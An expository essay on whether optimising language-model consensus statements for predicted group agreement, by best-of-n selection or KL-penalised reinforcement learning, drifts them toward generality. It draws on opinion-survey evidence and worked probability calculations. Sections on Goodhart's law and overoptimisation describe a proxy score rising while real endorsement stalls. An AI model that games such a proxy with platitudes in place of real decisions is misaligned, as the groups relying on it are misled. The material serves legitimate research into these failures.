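# How selecting and training for predicted agreement pushes statements toward generality

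## Predicted agreement as a target, and two ways to optimise it

Some AI systems write a statement on behalf of a group of people who disagree. One language model drafts candidate statements. A second model, trained on people's ratings of earlier statements, estimates how much each member of the group would agree with each draft, and the system offers the group the draft that scores best on these estimates. Designers can optimise for the estimates lightly or heavily. Heavy optimisation may also make the statements more general, because a statement that almost everyone can accept often leaves most of the matter open.

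Take the question of whether to lower the speed limit on roads, which Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, put to a group of British participants. One participant wanted to keep the higher limits but to cut the 30 mph limit in built-up areas and enforce it better. Another wanted lower limits for the sake of fuel, pollution and road deaths. A third found the limits mainly fine and approved of the reductions already in place near schools and parks. Suppose that a system has two drafts for these three people:

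> The speed limit in built-up areas should fall from 30 to 20 miles per hour.

> Roads should be safe for everyone who uses them.

The 20 mph draft proposes an action that a council could take and the third participant could object to. All three participants could probably sign the safe-roads draft, but they would know no more about the speed limit than before.

### From written opinions to one statement

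In the system built by Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind, each member of a small group writes a short paragraph giving their opinion on a question. A language model, called the base model, receives the question and the opinions and writes sixteen drafts. An endorsement predictor then takes the question, one person's opinion and one draft, and returns a predicted score. It does this for every pairing of person and draft, so a group of five yields eighty scores. An aggregation rule combines each draft's five scores into one group score, and the system keeps the draft with the highest group score.

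The predictor learns from people's ratings of drafts on a seven-point agreement scale. The researchers turned those ratings into pairs and trained the model to predict which of two statements a given person had rated higher. Its score is therefore a stand-in for the agreement that person would report if asked. No step of the procedure scores how much a draft would settle, such as whether it would change any road signs, so this affects the outcome only if it changes someone's predicted agreement.

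The aggregation rule needs a closer look, because "acceptable to the group" has more than one meaning. Bakker and colleagues used a family of rules from welfare economics with one adjustable number, α, for aversion to inequality:

group score = [ (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₘ^(1−α)) / m ]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₘ are the predicted scores of the m members. At α = 0 the formula gives the plain average, and the utilitarian rule is to choose the draft with the highest average. As α grows without limit, only the lowest score counts, and the egalitarian rule is to choose the draft whose lowest score is highest. The DeepMind researchers called this rule Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged arrangements by the condition of the worst-off. At α = 1 a separate formula applies, based on the product of the scores. Suppose that draft A has predicted scores of 7, 7 and 2 and draft B has 5, 5 and 5.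 The averages are 5.3 and 5, so A wins under the utilitarian rule. The lowest scores are 2 and 5, so B wins under the egalitarian rule. B also wins under the product rule (98 against 125). These comparisons assume that one person's 5 means the same as another's.

### Best-of-n selection

Choosing among the sixteen drafts is a case of best-of-n selection. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines this method as drawing n outputs independently from the base model, scoring each, and returning the one with the highest score. Increasing n raises the score of the returned output but also moves it further from what the base model would ordinarily write.

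Researchers measure that movement by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each statement drawn from the optimised process, they divide its probability under that process by its probability under the base model, then take the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over many statements, measured in nats. It is zero when optimisation has not changed the probabilities.

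For best-of-n selection, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation replaces each draft's score with its rank among everything the base model might write, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draft is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale. The best of n drafts falls below a point u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of the best draft's rank is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning drafts gives the bound.

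*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though several earlier papers had treated it as exact. The paper also showed that the selected draft outscores a fresh single draft at most n/(n + 1) of the time.

| Drafts (n) | Ceiling on KL divergence (nats) | Ceiling on win rate against one fresh draft |
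|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |

The ceiling can be far above the actual divergence. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with only two possible outputs, equally likely, one of which scores better. As the system draws more drafts, selection makes the better output nearly certain, but the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula is close to the actual divergence when every output is improbable and n is small enough that drafts rarely repeat. Paragraphs of free text usually meet these conditions.

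The formula also implies that each further nat takes roughly 2.7 times as many drafts, so best-of-n would need about 60,000 drafts to reach ten nats. KL divergence measures the size of a shift but not its direction, so a shift of 1.84 nats might consist of better grammar, a warmer tone or less specific content.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The alternative is to use reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the statements. The model writes a statement and receives the predicted group score as a reward, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring statements more likely. After enough rounds, it writes such statements on the first attempt.

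Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what goes wrong if the reward is the only goal. The best possible writer then puts all its probability on the single text with the highest score, or on several if they tie. A better predictor would not help, since the same collapse would follow from a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. The usual remedy is to charge for departures from the base model, so that training maximises

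average predicted score − β × KL divergence from the base model

where β is the price of each nat. The problem has an exact ideal solution:

new probability of a statement = base probability × exp(score/β) / Z

The constant Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the base model writes statement A once for every ten times it writes statement B, and A scores one point higher. At β = 1, the formula multiplies A's odds against B by 2.7, so B is still more common. At β = 0.25, the factor is 55, and A becomes more than five times as common as B. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and B almost never appears.

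Physicists know this exponential form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists had derived it by the 2000s. Language-model researchers largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian updating, as does *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), with the base model as the prior and exp(score/β) in place of the evidence. A statement with a prior of zero therefore stays at zero. Both the ideal solution and best-of-n selection can only shift weight among statements that the base model already writes, however rarely, so neither will find a bland statement if the base model never produces one.

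The two methods are closely related but do not give the same results. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, whereas the exponential formula responds to the size of the gaps between them. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* reports that the two are guaranteed to match only as n grows large. In its example with three possible outputs, best-of-n selection fell short of the best available trade-off between score and divergence until n reached about 50. Actual training, too, only approximates the ideal solution. When asking what happens under stronger optimisation, though, a larger n and a smaller β both increase the amount of search.

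### What makes a statement general

A statement is more general the more positions and courses of action it is compatible with, and more specific the more it rules out. The safe-roads draft is compatible with raising the speed limit, lowering it, or spending the money on crossings. The 20 mph draft rules out nearly all of these options.

People often call general statements "vague", but vagueness concerns unclear boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* defines a term as vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. "Drive slowly near schools" is vague in this sense because nobody can say where "near" ends. A general statement may have clear boundaries and still leave out detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a man with three sisters who says he is going to visit one of them. His meaning is clear, but he hasn't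 said which sister. "The limit should be either 20 or 30 miles per hour" is general in the same way, because it gives two exact speeds without choosing between them. The entry warns that some linguists call this property vagueness too, and studies of consensus statements do not always distinguish generality from vagueness.

Abstraction means stating principles instead of measures. It often makes a statement more general, but "no gain in journey time can justify a single death" is an abstract principle that rules out many road policies, while "the council should do something about the signs on the High Street" is concrete and rules out very little.

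A short statement isn't necessarily general, either. "Twenty miles per hour everywhere" is only five words but highly specific. In a study of policy drafting by Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, one student who was trying to raise predicted support concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". Another instead added words to mask what the policy meant.

The same study offers a usable scale of specificity, adapted from a scheme for coding statutes. A statement gets 0 for no clear stance, 1 for a general direction, 2 for one specified parameter and 3 for several parameters that depend on each other. "Speed limits should come down" would get 1, the 20 mph draft would get 2, and a 20 mph limit only in school hours and only on streets with crossings would get 3. On twelve pilot statements, two human coders and a language model agreed closely on specificity (a Cohen's kappa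 of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). The scale measures generality only roughly, because it counts parameters rather than the positions that a statement leaves open.

Ravi and colleagues asked 44 students to write and revise policies to raise the support that a language model, GPT-4.1, predicted among 90 people whom an AI system had interviewed. Average predicted support rose from near 50% to roughly 70–75%. The researchers observe that the score did not inherently reward specific policies, and some students said in interviews that vague or emotionally resonant wording had raised their scores. This fits the suspicion about search only loosely, because the experiment varied whether students could explore the reasons behind the predictions, not how hard they searched. Average specificity hardly differed between the two conditions (1.68 against 1.57, a gap that chance could easily explain).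 It differed more between topics, with students in both conditions writing more specific policies on the minimum wage than on whether firms should favour domestic applicants. This may be because a minimum wage is naturally stated as a number, but task order could also explain it, since every student did the wage task first.

General statements can be useful. "Roads should be safe" is true, and a town might need to establish it before arguing about money. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2007) holds that agreement on abstract formulations such as freedom of speech is crucial to making constitutions. He also describes the limits of such agreement. In a passage quoted in Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), he notes that people who all know that murder is wrong still disagree about abortion. A general statement does harm when a group needed a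 decision and took the statement's high score as a sign that it had made one.

### The claim, and what could change it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people optimise it. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, apply it to best-of-n selection with a learned score, where optimising the proxy can degrade the true reward and more drafts make the problem worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and for consensus statements it means that the predicted score keeps rising while actual endorsement stalls or falls. The measure can fail in two ways here. The predictor may give general statements higher scores than people would. Or it may correctly predict that people endorse a general statement, but their endorsement may be a poor guide to whether the statement answers their question. A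 more accurate predictor would fix only the first problem.

The claim to be tested is that the chosen statement becomes more general as search increases. Under the exponential formula, search increases as β falls, and the rate at which average generality changes with 1/β equals the covariance between generality and group score among the statements the writer currently produces. Average generality therefore rises when the more general of these statements tend to score higher, and falls when they tend to score lower. The statements produced change with search, so the direction can reverse. For example, once optimisation has removed the clumsy drafts, a specific compromise that suits everybody might outscore the platitudes.

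People can agree on specifics. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes legal disputants who cannot agree on an abstraction and so move to more specific questions, where they can agree on a result. Similarly, neighbours who disagree about liberty and safety may all want a 20 mph limit outside the primary school.

No published experiment appears to have varied the amount of search and measured how general the resulting consensus statements were, so the case for or against the claim has to rest on evidence about its parts. The answer could change with how much search the system performs, which errors the endorsement predictor makes, and which rule combines the members' scores into one.

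## Do people agree more on general statements? Evidence from opinion surveys

Selecting for agreement can favour general statements only if people agree with general statements more readily than specific ones, or a model predicts that they do. Political scientists were testing something close to this by the 1950s. Many theorists held that democracy depends on near-universal agreement about its basic principles, and survey researchers wanted to know whether citizens did agree. They found that citizens' agreement depended heavily on how abstractly the interviewer phrased the question.

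### Principles and their applications

For *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) interviewed voters in the university cities of Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. They drew a random 1% of the names on each city's list of registered voters and asked these people whether they agreed or disagreed with a series of statements. Five of the statements expressed a principle of democracy in abstract terms, and another ten applied the principles to particular people and situations.

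Between 94.7% and 98.0% of respondents agreed with each principle. None of the ten applications reached 90% agreement in either city. The table shows three of the principles beside applications that follow from or contradict them.

| Principle (at least 94.7% agreed) | Application | Answers in both cities |
|---|---|---|
| "Public officials should be chosen by majority vote" | If voters legally elect a Communist as mayor, the people should keep him out of office | 50–75% agreed |
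| "Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy" | Only taxpayers should vote in a city referendum on tax-supported projects | More than 75% agreed |
| "The minority should be free to criticize majority decisions" | The city should let a person make a speech against churches and religion | 50–75% agreed |

Allowing only taxpayers to vote on how a city spends its money contradicts the principle that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, because people who pay no tax are citizens too. Given the two rates of agreement, at least two-thirds of the respondents must have accepted both the principle and the restriction.

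The study probably exaggerates the gap between support for the principles and support for their applications, for two reasons. First, three of the six applications that divided both cities most evenly concerned Communists, whom most Americans disliked in 1960, so the researchers had changed the target of the principle as well as the level of detail. But the other three concerned poorly informed voters, doctors voting as a bloc and critics of religion. Second, some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer says. Agreement was the democratic answer to all five principles but to only four of the ten applications, so this habit would have raised support for the principles and lowered it for the applications. It cannot explain the whole gap, because three of those four applications still divided both cities.

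A harder problem is that these principles are abstract but not always general. Taken literally, "every citizen should have an equal chance" rules out a lot, including a referendum in which only taxpayers can vote. The respondents seem to have understood it more loosely, allowing exceptions they considered reasonable. The study is therefore direct evidence that abstract wording attracts agreement, but it is evidence about generality only to the extent that people treat a principle as leaving its applications open. Even so, a gap of this size would greatly affect whether several people all accept a statement, as a calculation for a group of five shows.

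Abstract wording did not always produce agreement. Prothro and Grigg also asked about the idea that there is only one truth, which some theorists considered essential to democracy and others fatal to it. Voters in both cities were closer to an even split than to a consensus for or against it.

McClosky (1964), in *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics*, took up the same dispute with much larger samples of about 3,000 delegates and alternates to the 1956 party conventions and about 1,500 members of the public. According to *The original democracy scale and its re-application*, lecture slides on this research, both samples overwhelmingly supported abstract principles but supported specific applications much less. However, fewer than 75% of the public accepted the "rules of the game", meaning norms of fair political conduct, and there was no consensus on ideas of equality. Abstract wording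 presumably increases agreement only when people don't disagree about the abstract principle.

More recent polls show a similar pattern for free speech. Naked Capitalism's *Americans Love Free Speech, Survey Finds* describes US polls from March and June 2024 that asked whether seven people with very different views should be allowed to speak. Large majorities supported free speech as a cornerstone of democracy, but fewer supported it for specific controversial speakers. Support for each of the seven speakers rose between the two polls, though some changes were within the margin of error. The size of the gap may therefore depend on when pollsters ask as well as how specific the question is.

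People may also agree with a principle only mildly. In a US poll by UMass Lowell, 78% agreed with the statement "I believe in free speech for all, no matter what their views might be", but only 45% agreed strongly. Another 13% neither agreed nor disagreed. DeepMind's predictor is trained on ratings on a seven-point scale, so a principle that everyone mildly accepts could still score lower than a specific proposal that people like more.

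### Why details cost support

Researchers who study racial attitudes use the term principle–implementation gap for cases where people endorse a goal but oppose the measures that would achieve it. One reason for such gaps is that people fill in the details of a general statement themselves. Suppose one resident would accept only a 20 mph speed limit, another only 30 mph, and a third either. Two of them would agree that "the limit should be 20." If residents accept any statement that allows a limit they like, all three would agree that "the limit should be either 20 or 30," though the first two would have different speeds in mind.

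The result reverses if the residents are wary and accept a statement only when they could live with everything it allows. The "either 20 or 30" statement then gets one vote, from the resident who doesn't mind which limit the council chooses, while "the limit should be 20" still gets two. Generality therefore loses support when readers are wary rather than generous. People are more likely to be wary when somebody they distrust will settle the details. Many drivers would object to "The council may charge drivers whatever it thinks fit" because it leaves so much open. People have less cause to be wary in an experiment where the statement has no consequences, so ratings collected there may favour general statements more than a real decision would.

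Details also raise considerations that the general principle leaves out. Prothro and Grigg infer that respondents who would not let a Communist speak were reacting to communism, since they supported free speech in general. Naming the speaker gave them a second thing to judge. Similarly, most people can support a higher minimum wage while picturing better-paid workers, but a proposal that states the amount and who will pay for it gives employers and taxpayers something to oppose.

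A third possibility is that people have not worked out what their principles imply. Prothro and Grigg favour this explanation because education predicted democratic answers to the applications better than income or city did. It doesn't explain every case. Among the highly educated, 75.8% in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee still wanted to limit the tax referendum to taxpayers. Some of them may have understood the implication and preferred the exception.

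Opposition to a specific statement can also overstate what people will resist in practice. In Tallahassee, 42.0% of respondents said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Yet a Black candidate had campaigned for that office a few months before the survey, and white residents had not tried to obstruct him. A system that learns from ratings would count those 42% as opponents, because ratings don't record what people tolerate.

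### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

Sunstein's "incompletely theorized agreements" show the opposite pattern, in which people agree on a particular outcome but not on the principle behind it. For example, some people support protecting endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, others because they want stable ecosystems or because an obscure plant might one day provide a medicine. If they had to agree on a theory first, they might never protect anything. Sunstein considers this a strength of legal reasoning, since judges with different philosophies have to decide cases together and can do so without refuting each other's deepest beliefs.

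In such cases the concrete statement is the widely acceptable one. If a whole neighbourhood wants a 20 mph limit outside the primary school, a system optimised strongly for agreement could shift towards proposing that limit, as long as the base model sometimes drafted it.

Sunstein's argument also shows that a statement can specify an action without giving reasons for it. The school speed limit specifies exactly what the council should do, and each neighbour can support it for their own reasons. Selection for agreement might therefore remove the reasons and keep the measure. It would remove the measure only if people disagreed about that too. Surveys like Prothro and Grigg's cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers wrote their specific statements to test a principle rather than to find proposals that most people could accept.

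Students using Agora, the policy-drafting platform built by Ravi and colleagues, were trying to raise predicted support for a policy, and some did so by changing its details rather than removing them. Students who could see only the overall level of support often lowered a figure, which makes a wage proposal more moderate but no less specific. One student who could also hear the interviewees' reasons proposed a higher general minimum wage and a still higher one for first responders. But adding detail did not always raise predicted support. Another student added a subsidy for small businesses and complained that the model "acted like it never existed".

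### Measuring support and specificity separately

To find out whether popular statements have less content, researchers need to score content without reference to popularity. Ravi and colleagues' rubric therefore instructs the scorer to judge quality independently of support. It includes a warning that an ambiguous line such as "the wage should be fair" may have high support but low quality, while a complex proposal with a clear stance may have low support but high quality. This warning is part of the scoring instructions, not an experimental result.

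The rubric scores specificity from 0 to 3. "We should make the economy better" scores 0, while a proposal to raise the minimum wage to $18, funded by a 10% tax on the top 1% and with stipends for small businesses, scores 3. A statement scores 3 rather than 2 if it explains how the policy would happen, for instance who pays, who enforces it or when it phases in. Two other scores cover justification (0 to 2) and whether the statement acknowledges other perspectives (0 or 1). The overall quality score is the average of the three scores after each is divided by its maximum. A submission that is nonsensical or not a genuine policy statement gets an overall score of zero.

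The overall quality score is a poor measure of generality because it also counts justification and perspective. "The limit outside the primary school should be 20" would get 2 for specificity and 0 for both justification and perspective, which gives an overall score of 0.22. "Roads should suit both drivers and walkers, because that helps everyone" would probably get 0 for specificity, 1 for a weak justification and 1 for perspective, which gives 0.5. The rubric thus lowers the scores of statements that leave out reasons, a practice Sunstein values. The specificity score alone is a better measure of drift towards generality.

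This also affects how to read the study's main result on support and quality. Students who could explore the interviewees' reasons wrote statements with an average quality of 0.46, against 0.35 for those who saw only the distribution of predicted support, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Both groups ended with similar predicted support, which Ravi and colleagues take as a sign that quality and popularity are different. But roughly four-fifths of the quality gap comes from the perspective score, and hardly any from specificity. The result therefore shows that a statement can reach the same predicted support while taking less account of opposing views, but not that support rises as specificity falls.

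A direct test would check whether each student's drafts lost detail as they gained support. Ravi and colleagues saved every draft, but they averaged each student's specificity scores across all revisions before comparing the groups, which hides any such trend. The support was also only predicted. The researchers checked the predictor against the interviewees' earlier votes on two fixed proposals, one of them a $30 minimum wage, and found an average accuracy of 82%. This does not show whether the interviewees would have accepted a vague draft that scored well.

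The specificity scores also have weaknesses. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the full set of statements, but its close agreement with the two human coders was measured on only twelve pilot statements, which the coders had already used to revise the rubric. Agreement could easily be lower on new statements, particularly odd or evasive ones that the pilot did not include. The model's scores were highly consistent across three runs, but it could have made the same mistakes each time.

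The definition of the lowest level is also a problem, because a statement gets 0 if it is purely aspirational and "anyone could agree" with it. To decide how specific a statement is, a scorer who follows this wording has to consider how popular it would be, so some of the relationship between low specificity and high support would follow from the definition. It would be safer to ask scorers only what the statement rules out.

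Scoring errors would distort the results most if they varied with the amount of search. Random mislabelling by the model would mostly add noise. But heavy selection may favour a certain style, such as long sentences full of qualifications, which a language model might wrongly score as policy detail. Measured specificity would then hold steady even as the statements lost actual detail. Human coders could check for this by scoring a sample from each level of search without knowing how much selection had produced each statement.

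## A worked calculation: five people, two kinds of statement

A small calculation can show how selecting for agreement makes statements more general, how far the effect goes, and when it reverses. The numbers are invented, on the assumption that people accept general statements more often than specific ones, as Prothro and Grigg's voters did with democratic principles.

Five residents want a joint statement about speed limits. One in five of the base model's drafts is general, like "Roads should be safe for everyone who uses them." The rest are specific, like the 20 mph draft. Each resident would accept 87% of the general drafts and 55% of the specific ones. Among drafts of the same kind, each resident's verdict is independent of the others'. To begin with, the endorsement predictor makes no mistakes and reports only whether each person would accept or reject a draft.

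### When all five must accept

Suppose a draft passes only if all five residents accept it. Because they decide independently, the chance of passing is one person's chance multiplied by itself five times:

general draft: 0.87⁵ = 0.498

specific draft: 0.55⁵ = 0.050

A single resident is 1.6 times as likely to accept a general draft as a specific one, but the group is ten times as likely to. Out of 1,000 drafts, 200 are general, and about 100 of these pass. The other 800 are specific, and about 40 pass. So 100 of the 140 passing drafts, or 71%, are general.

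The system draws n drafts and picks at random among those that pass. If none passes, it picks at random among all n. A single draft fails 86% of the time, so all n fail with probability 0.86ⁿ. General drafts are only about 12% of the failures (100 out of 860), which gives

share of general statements = 0.71 × (1 − 0.86ⁿ) + 0.12 × 0.86ⁿ

| Drafts (n) | Chance that at least one passes | Chance that the chosen statement is general |
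|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 20% |
| 4 | 45% | 39% |
| 16 | 91% | 66% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 71% |

More search raises the share of chosen statements that are general, but only up to 71%. Once the system is almost certain to find a passing draft, it doesn't favor one passing draft over another, and nearly three in ten of its choices are specific statements that everyone accepts.

The share of general statements rises with n only because it becomes less likely that every draft fails. If the system kept drawing until a draft passed, 71% of its statements would be general from the start. A designer who sees generality rise with n may therefore be seeing the system fail less often, rather than favor general drafts more strongly among those that pass.

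### Changing the rule and the size of the group

The cap depends on how much more often general drafts pass than specific ones. The odds that a base-model draft is general are 1 to 4, and selection multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two pass rates. A stricter rule or a larger group increases the ratio.

| Who must accept | General drafts that pass | Specific drafts that pass | Cap on the general share |
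|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 98% | 59% | 29% |
| Four of five | 87% | 26% | 46% |
| Five of five | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| Ten of ten | 25% | 0.3% | 96% |

Under majority rule, most of the specific drafts also pass, so the general share rises only from 20% to 29%. It reaches 29% by the fourth draft, and drawing more doesn't raise it. Under unanimity, each extra person multiplies the odds of a general statement by 1.6, which is why doubling the group affects the cap so much.

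However, a system may need many drafts to get near the cap. With ten residents, only about 5% of drafts pass, so a system that draws sixteen finds a passing draft 57% of the time. Its chosen statement is general 62% of the time, slightly less often than with five residents (66%). With 64 drafts, the chosen statement is general 93% of the time for ten residents and 71% for five. Researchers who compared group sizes only at sixteen drafts could therefore conclude that size makes little difference, even though it makes a large one at 64.

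### When people's verdicts go together

Neighbours share streets, commutes and local newspapers, so they often accept or reject the same things. Suppose the five residents all give the same verdict on half of the drafts and decide independently on the other half. Each person still accepts 87% of general drafts and 55% of specific ones. But specific drafts now pass unanimously 30% of the time instead of 5%, because when the verdict is shared, all five accept whenever one does. General drafts pass 68% of the time, and the cap falls from 71% to 36%. If the residents always agreed, the group would behave like a single person, and the cap would be 28% whatever the group's size or voting rule.

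Opposed camps have the reverse effect. Suppose drivers and cyclists want opposite things, so only two or three of the five residents accept any specific draft. The average acceptance rate can still be 55%, but no specific draft passes unanimously, so every draft that passes is general.

Verdicts can also be correlated for one kind of draft and not the other. Five people who live on the same short street may have identical interests in any concrete proposal for it, so they all accept or all reject each specific draft, while their objections to general drafts are personal and unrelated. All five then accept 55% of specific drafts and 50% of general ones. Heavy search lowers the share of general drafts from the base model's 20% to 18%, even though each resident is still more likely to accept a general draft than a specific one.

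Researchers therefore cannot determine even the direction of the drift from the percentage of people who agree with each statement, which is what opinion surveys usually report. They would also need to know how often all the members of a group agree with the same statement.

### When the predictor makes mistakes

The calculation so far assumes a perfect endorsement predictor. Suppose instead that it gets each verdict wrong with probability 0.2, whether the true answer is yes or no. It then predicts acceptance of a general draft with probability 0.87 × 0.8 + 0.13 × 0.2 = 0.722, and of a specific draft with probability 0.53. Raised to the fifth power, these become 0.196 and 0.042, and the cap falls from 71% to 54%. Random errors weaken the drift because they make the two kinds of draft look more alike.

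Wrong acceptances cause most of this fall. If the predictor missed 20% of the true acceptances but reported no false ones, it would cut both pass rates by the same factor and leave the cap at 71%. The system would need about three times as many drafts to find one that passed. If it instead turned 20% of the true rejections into acceptances and made no other mistakes, the cap would fall to 57%. Specific drafts gain more from such mistakes because people reject them more often.

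A biased predictor can have the opposite effect. Suppose its predictions are exact for specific drafts, but it predicts that each resident would accept 97% of general drafts when the true figure is 87%. The predicted pass rate for general drafts is then 0.97⁵, or 0.859, and the cap rises from 71% to 81%. If the predictor instead underestimated acceptance of general drafts by ten points, the cap would fall to 57%.

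The form of the error matters as well as its size. The noisy predictor gets 20% of all verdicts wrong. The predictor that overrates general drafts may get only 2% wrong, since its ten-point error applies to a fifth of the drafts, but it is the one that increases the drift. It is also only slightly better at finding drafts that everyone accepts. After heavy search, all five residents actually accept the noisy predictor's choices 63% of the time and the biased predictor's choices 66% of the time. Unanimity makes small errors serious because one wrongly predicted acceptance can be enough to pass a draft that should fail.

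More search cannot raise these two percentages. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same kind of limit in programming. They had language models write many solutions to each problem, kept those that passed a standard set of tests, and then ran a much more thorough set on them. Generating more solutions made it more likely that one would pass the standard tests, but did not make a passing solution more likely to be correct. Weaker models had a higher proportion of faulty programs among their passing solutions, so in many cases a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by a strong one.

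Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a benefit to each correct program and a penalty to each faulty program that passed. With realistic penalties, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though the calculation ignored the cost of computing. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard problems a larger fraction of the passing programs are faulty. A consensus system could have the same difficulty with divisive questions, because if almost no statement has everyone's real support, most of the statements that pass may do so by mistake.

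Theoretical work often summarises a predictor's errors in a single number, which can hide whether it overrates or underrates general drafts. Aminian and colleagues limit the possible damage with a measure that equals the mean squared error when search is lightest and approaches the square of the single largest error as search increases. The largest error matters more under heavy search because heavy search finds rare, large mistakes. But squaring removes the sign, so overrating every general draft by ten points counts the same as underrating it by ten points, although overrating raises the cap and underrating lowers it.

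### Training a writer on the same verdicts

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reaches the same 71% limit. Suppose again that the predictor is perfect, and that the writer gets a reward of 1 for a draft all five residents accept and 0 for any other. Under the exponential formula, training multiplies the odds of each passing draft relative to each failing one by exp(1/β).

All passing drafts become more likely by the same factor, so their relative proportions do not change. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that training preserves the ratio between any two outputs with equal reward, at any β. If the base model writes one passing sentence fifteen times as often as another, the ideal trained writer does too. Lowering β removes the failing drafts but does not change the proportions among the passing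 ones.

As β approaches zero, the ideal solution converges to the base model's own distribution restricted to the drafts that pass. Dymetman (2026) proves this in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and calls the limit the filtered model. It is the closest to the base model, in KL divergence, of all models that never produce a failing draft. Best-of-n selection converges to the same distribution, because with enough drafts it picks at random from the ones that pass. Both methods therefore produce general statements 71% of the time in the limit.

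In this pass/fail model, the two methods also agree at intermediate strengths. Each changes only the total probability of passing and keeps the base model's proportions among passing drafts and among failing ones, so for every n, some β gives exactly the same writer. Four drafts correspond to a β of about 0.61, sixteen to 0.24 and sixty-four to 0.09.

The distance from the base model is also limited. Dymetman shows that as the number of drafts grows, the KL divergence approaches minus the logarithm of the base model's pass rate, which is 1.97 nats here. It is already 1.50 nats with best-of-16. Because all passing drafts tie, it can never reach 3.17 nats, the usual ceiling for sixty-four drafts.

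The same β can also produce very different pass rates, depending on the consensus rule and the size of the group. For 90% of the writer's statements to pass, β must be about 0.67 under majority rule, 0.25 under unanimity among five people, and 0.20 under unanimity among ten. Dymetman recommends reporting the target pass rate instead, since it has the same meaning whatever the base model. This would be a sensible precaution when comparing consensus rules, because a difference in generality between two rules might otherwise only show that one writer had been trained much closer to its limit.

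The common limit depends on two conditions that real training may not meet. One is that a draft always gets the same verdict. If a new group judged the draft each time, its reward would be its average pass rate, which is about 0.5 for general drafts and 0.05 for specific ones. As β approached zero, the ideal writer would then produce only general drafts.

The other condition is that the writer can represent the filtered model. Dymetman tested what happens when it can't, using "texts" of three symbols that pass if the first symbol matches the last. The writer chose each symbol based only on the one before it, so it could not reliably match the last symbol to the first while varying the middle one. At low β, it put 97% of its probability on the three of the nine valid texts that repeat a single symbol. At an even lower β, it put 97% on one text. Other settings of the writer came much closer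 to the filtered model, but training did not select them because their texts passed less often.

A consensus writer that collapsed like this might give the same few statements every time it was asked a particular question. These might all be general or all specific, so the 71% figure would no longer describe them. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to avoid the collapse, which is to train the model to approximate the filtered distribution directly, with an adjustable balance between getting answers right and covering the full variety of right answers. In a test on formal mathematical proofs, this method covered more of the possible solutions than any earlier method. It would make collapse less likely in a consensus writer but would not remove the drift toward generality, because the filtered distribution is already 71% general.

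### When scores are graded

Predictors in actual systems return graded scores, and selection favours the best draft over one that is only acceptable. To see the effect, suppose the group scores of general drafts follow one normal distribution and those of specific drafts follow another. The unit is one standard deviation of the specific drafts' scores, and their average is set to zero. λ stands for 1/β, so a larger λ means more search.

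Reweighting multiplies each draft's probability by exp(λ × score). For a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, the average of that factor is exp(λm + λ²v/2). Dividing the result for general drafts by the result for specific drafts gives

change in the log-odds of a general statement = λ × (mean gap) + λ² × (general variance − specific variance)/2

The mean gap is the general drafts' average score minus the specific drafts' average. If general drafts score higher on average, the mean-gap term pushes towards generality. The variance term pushes towards whichever kind has the more widely spread scores. Because the variance term grows with the square of λ, it outweighs the mean-gap term once λ is large enough, unless the two variances are equal.

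Suppose general drafts score 1 point higher on average than specific drafts but have a variance of 0.75 instead of 1. The change in log-odds is then λ − λ²/8. At λ = 4, it equals 2, which raises the general share from 20% to 65%. At λ = 8, it equals zero, so the share is back at 20%. At λ = 12, fewer than one statement in a thousand is general.

The share of general statements peaks at λ = 4 because reweighting raises the average score of each kind by λ times its variance. At that point, the average has risen from 1 to 4 for general drafts and from 0 to 4 for specific ones. Beyond it, the specific drafts the writer still produces score higher on average than the general ones, so the covariance between generality and score becomes negative and more search makes statements more specific.

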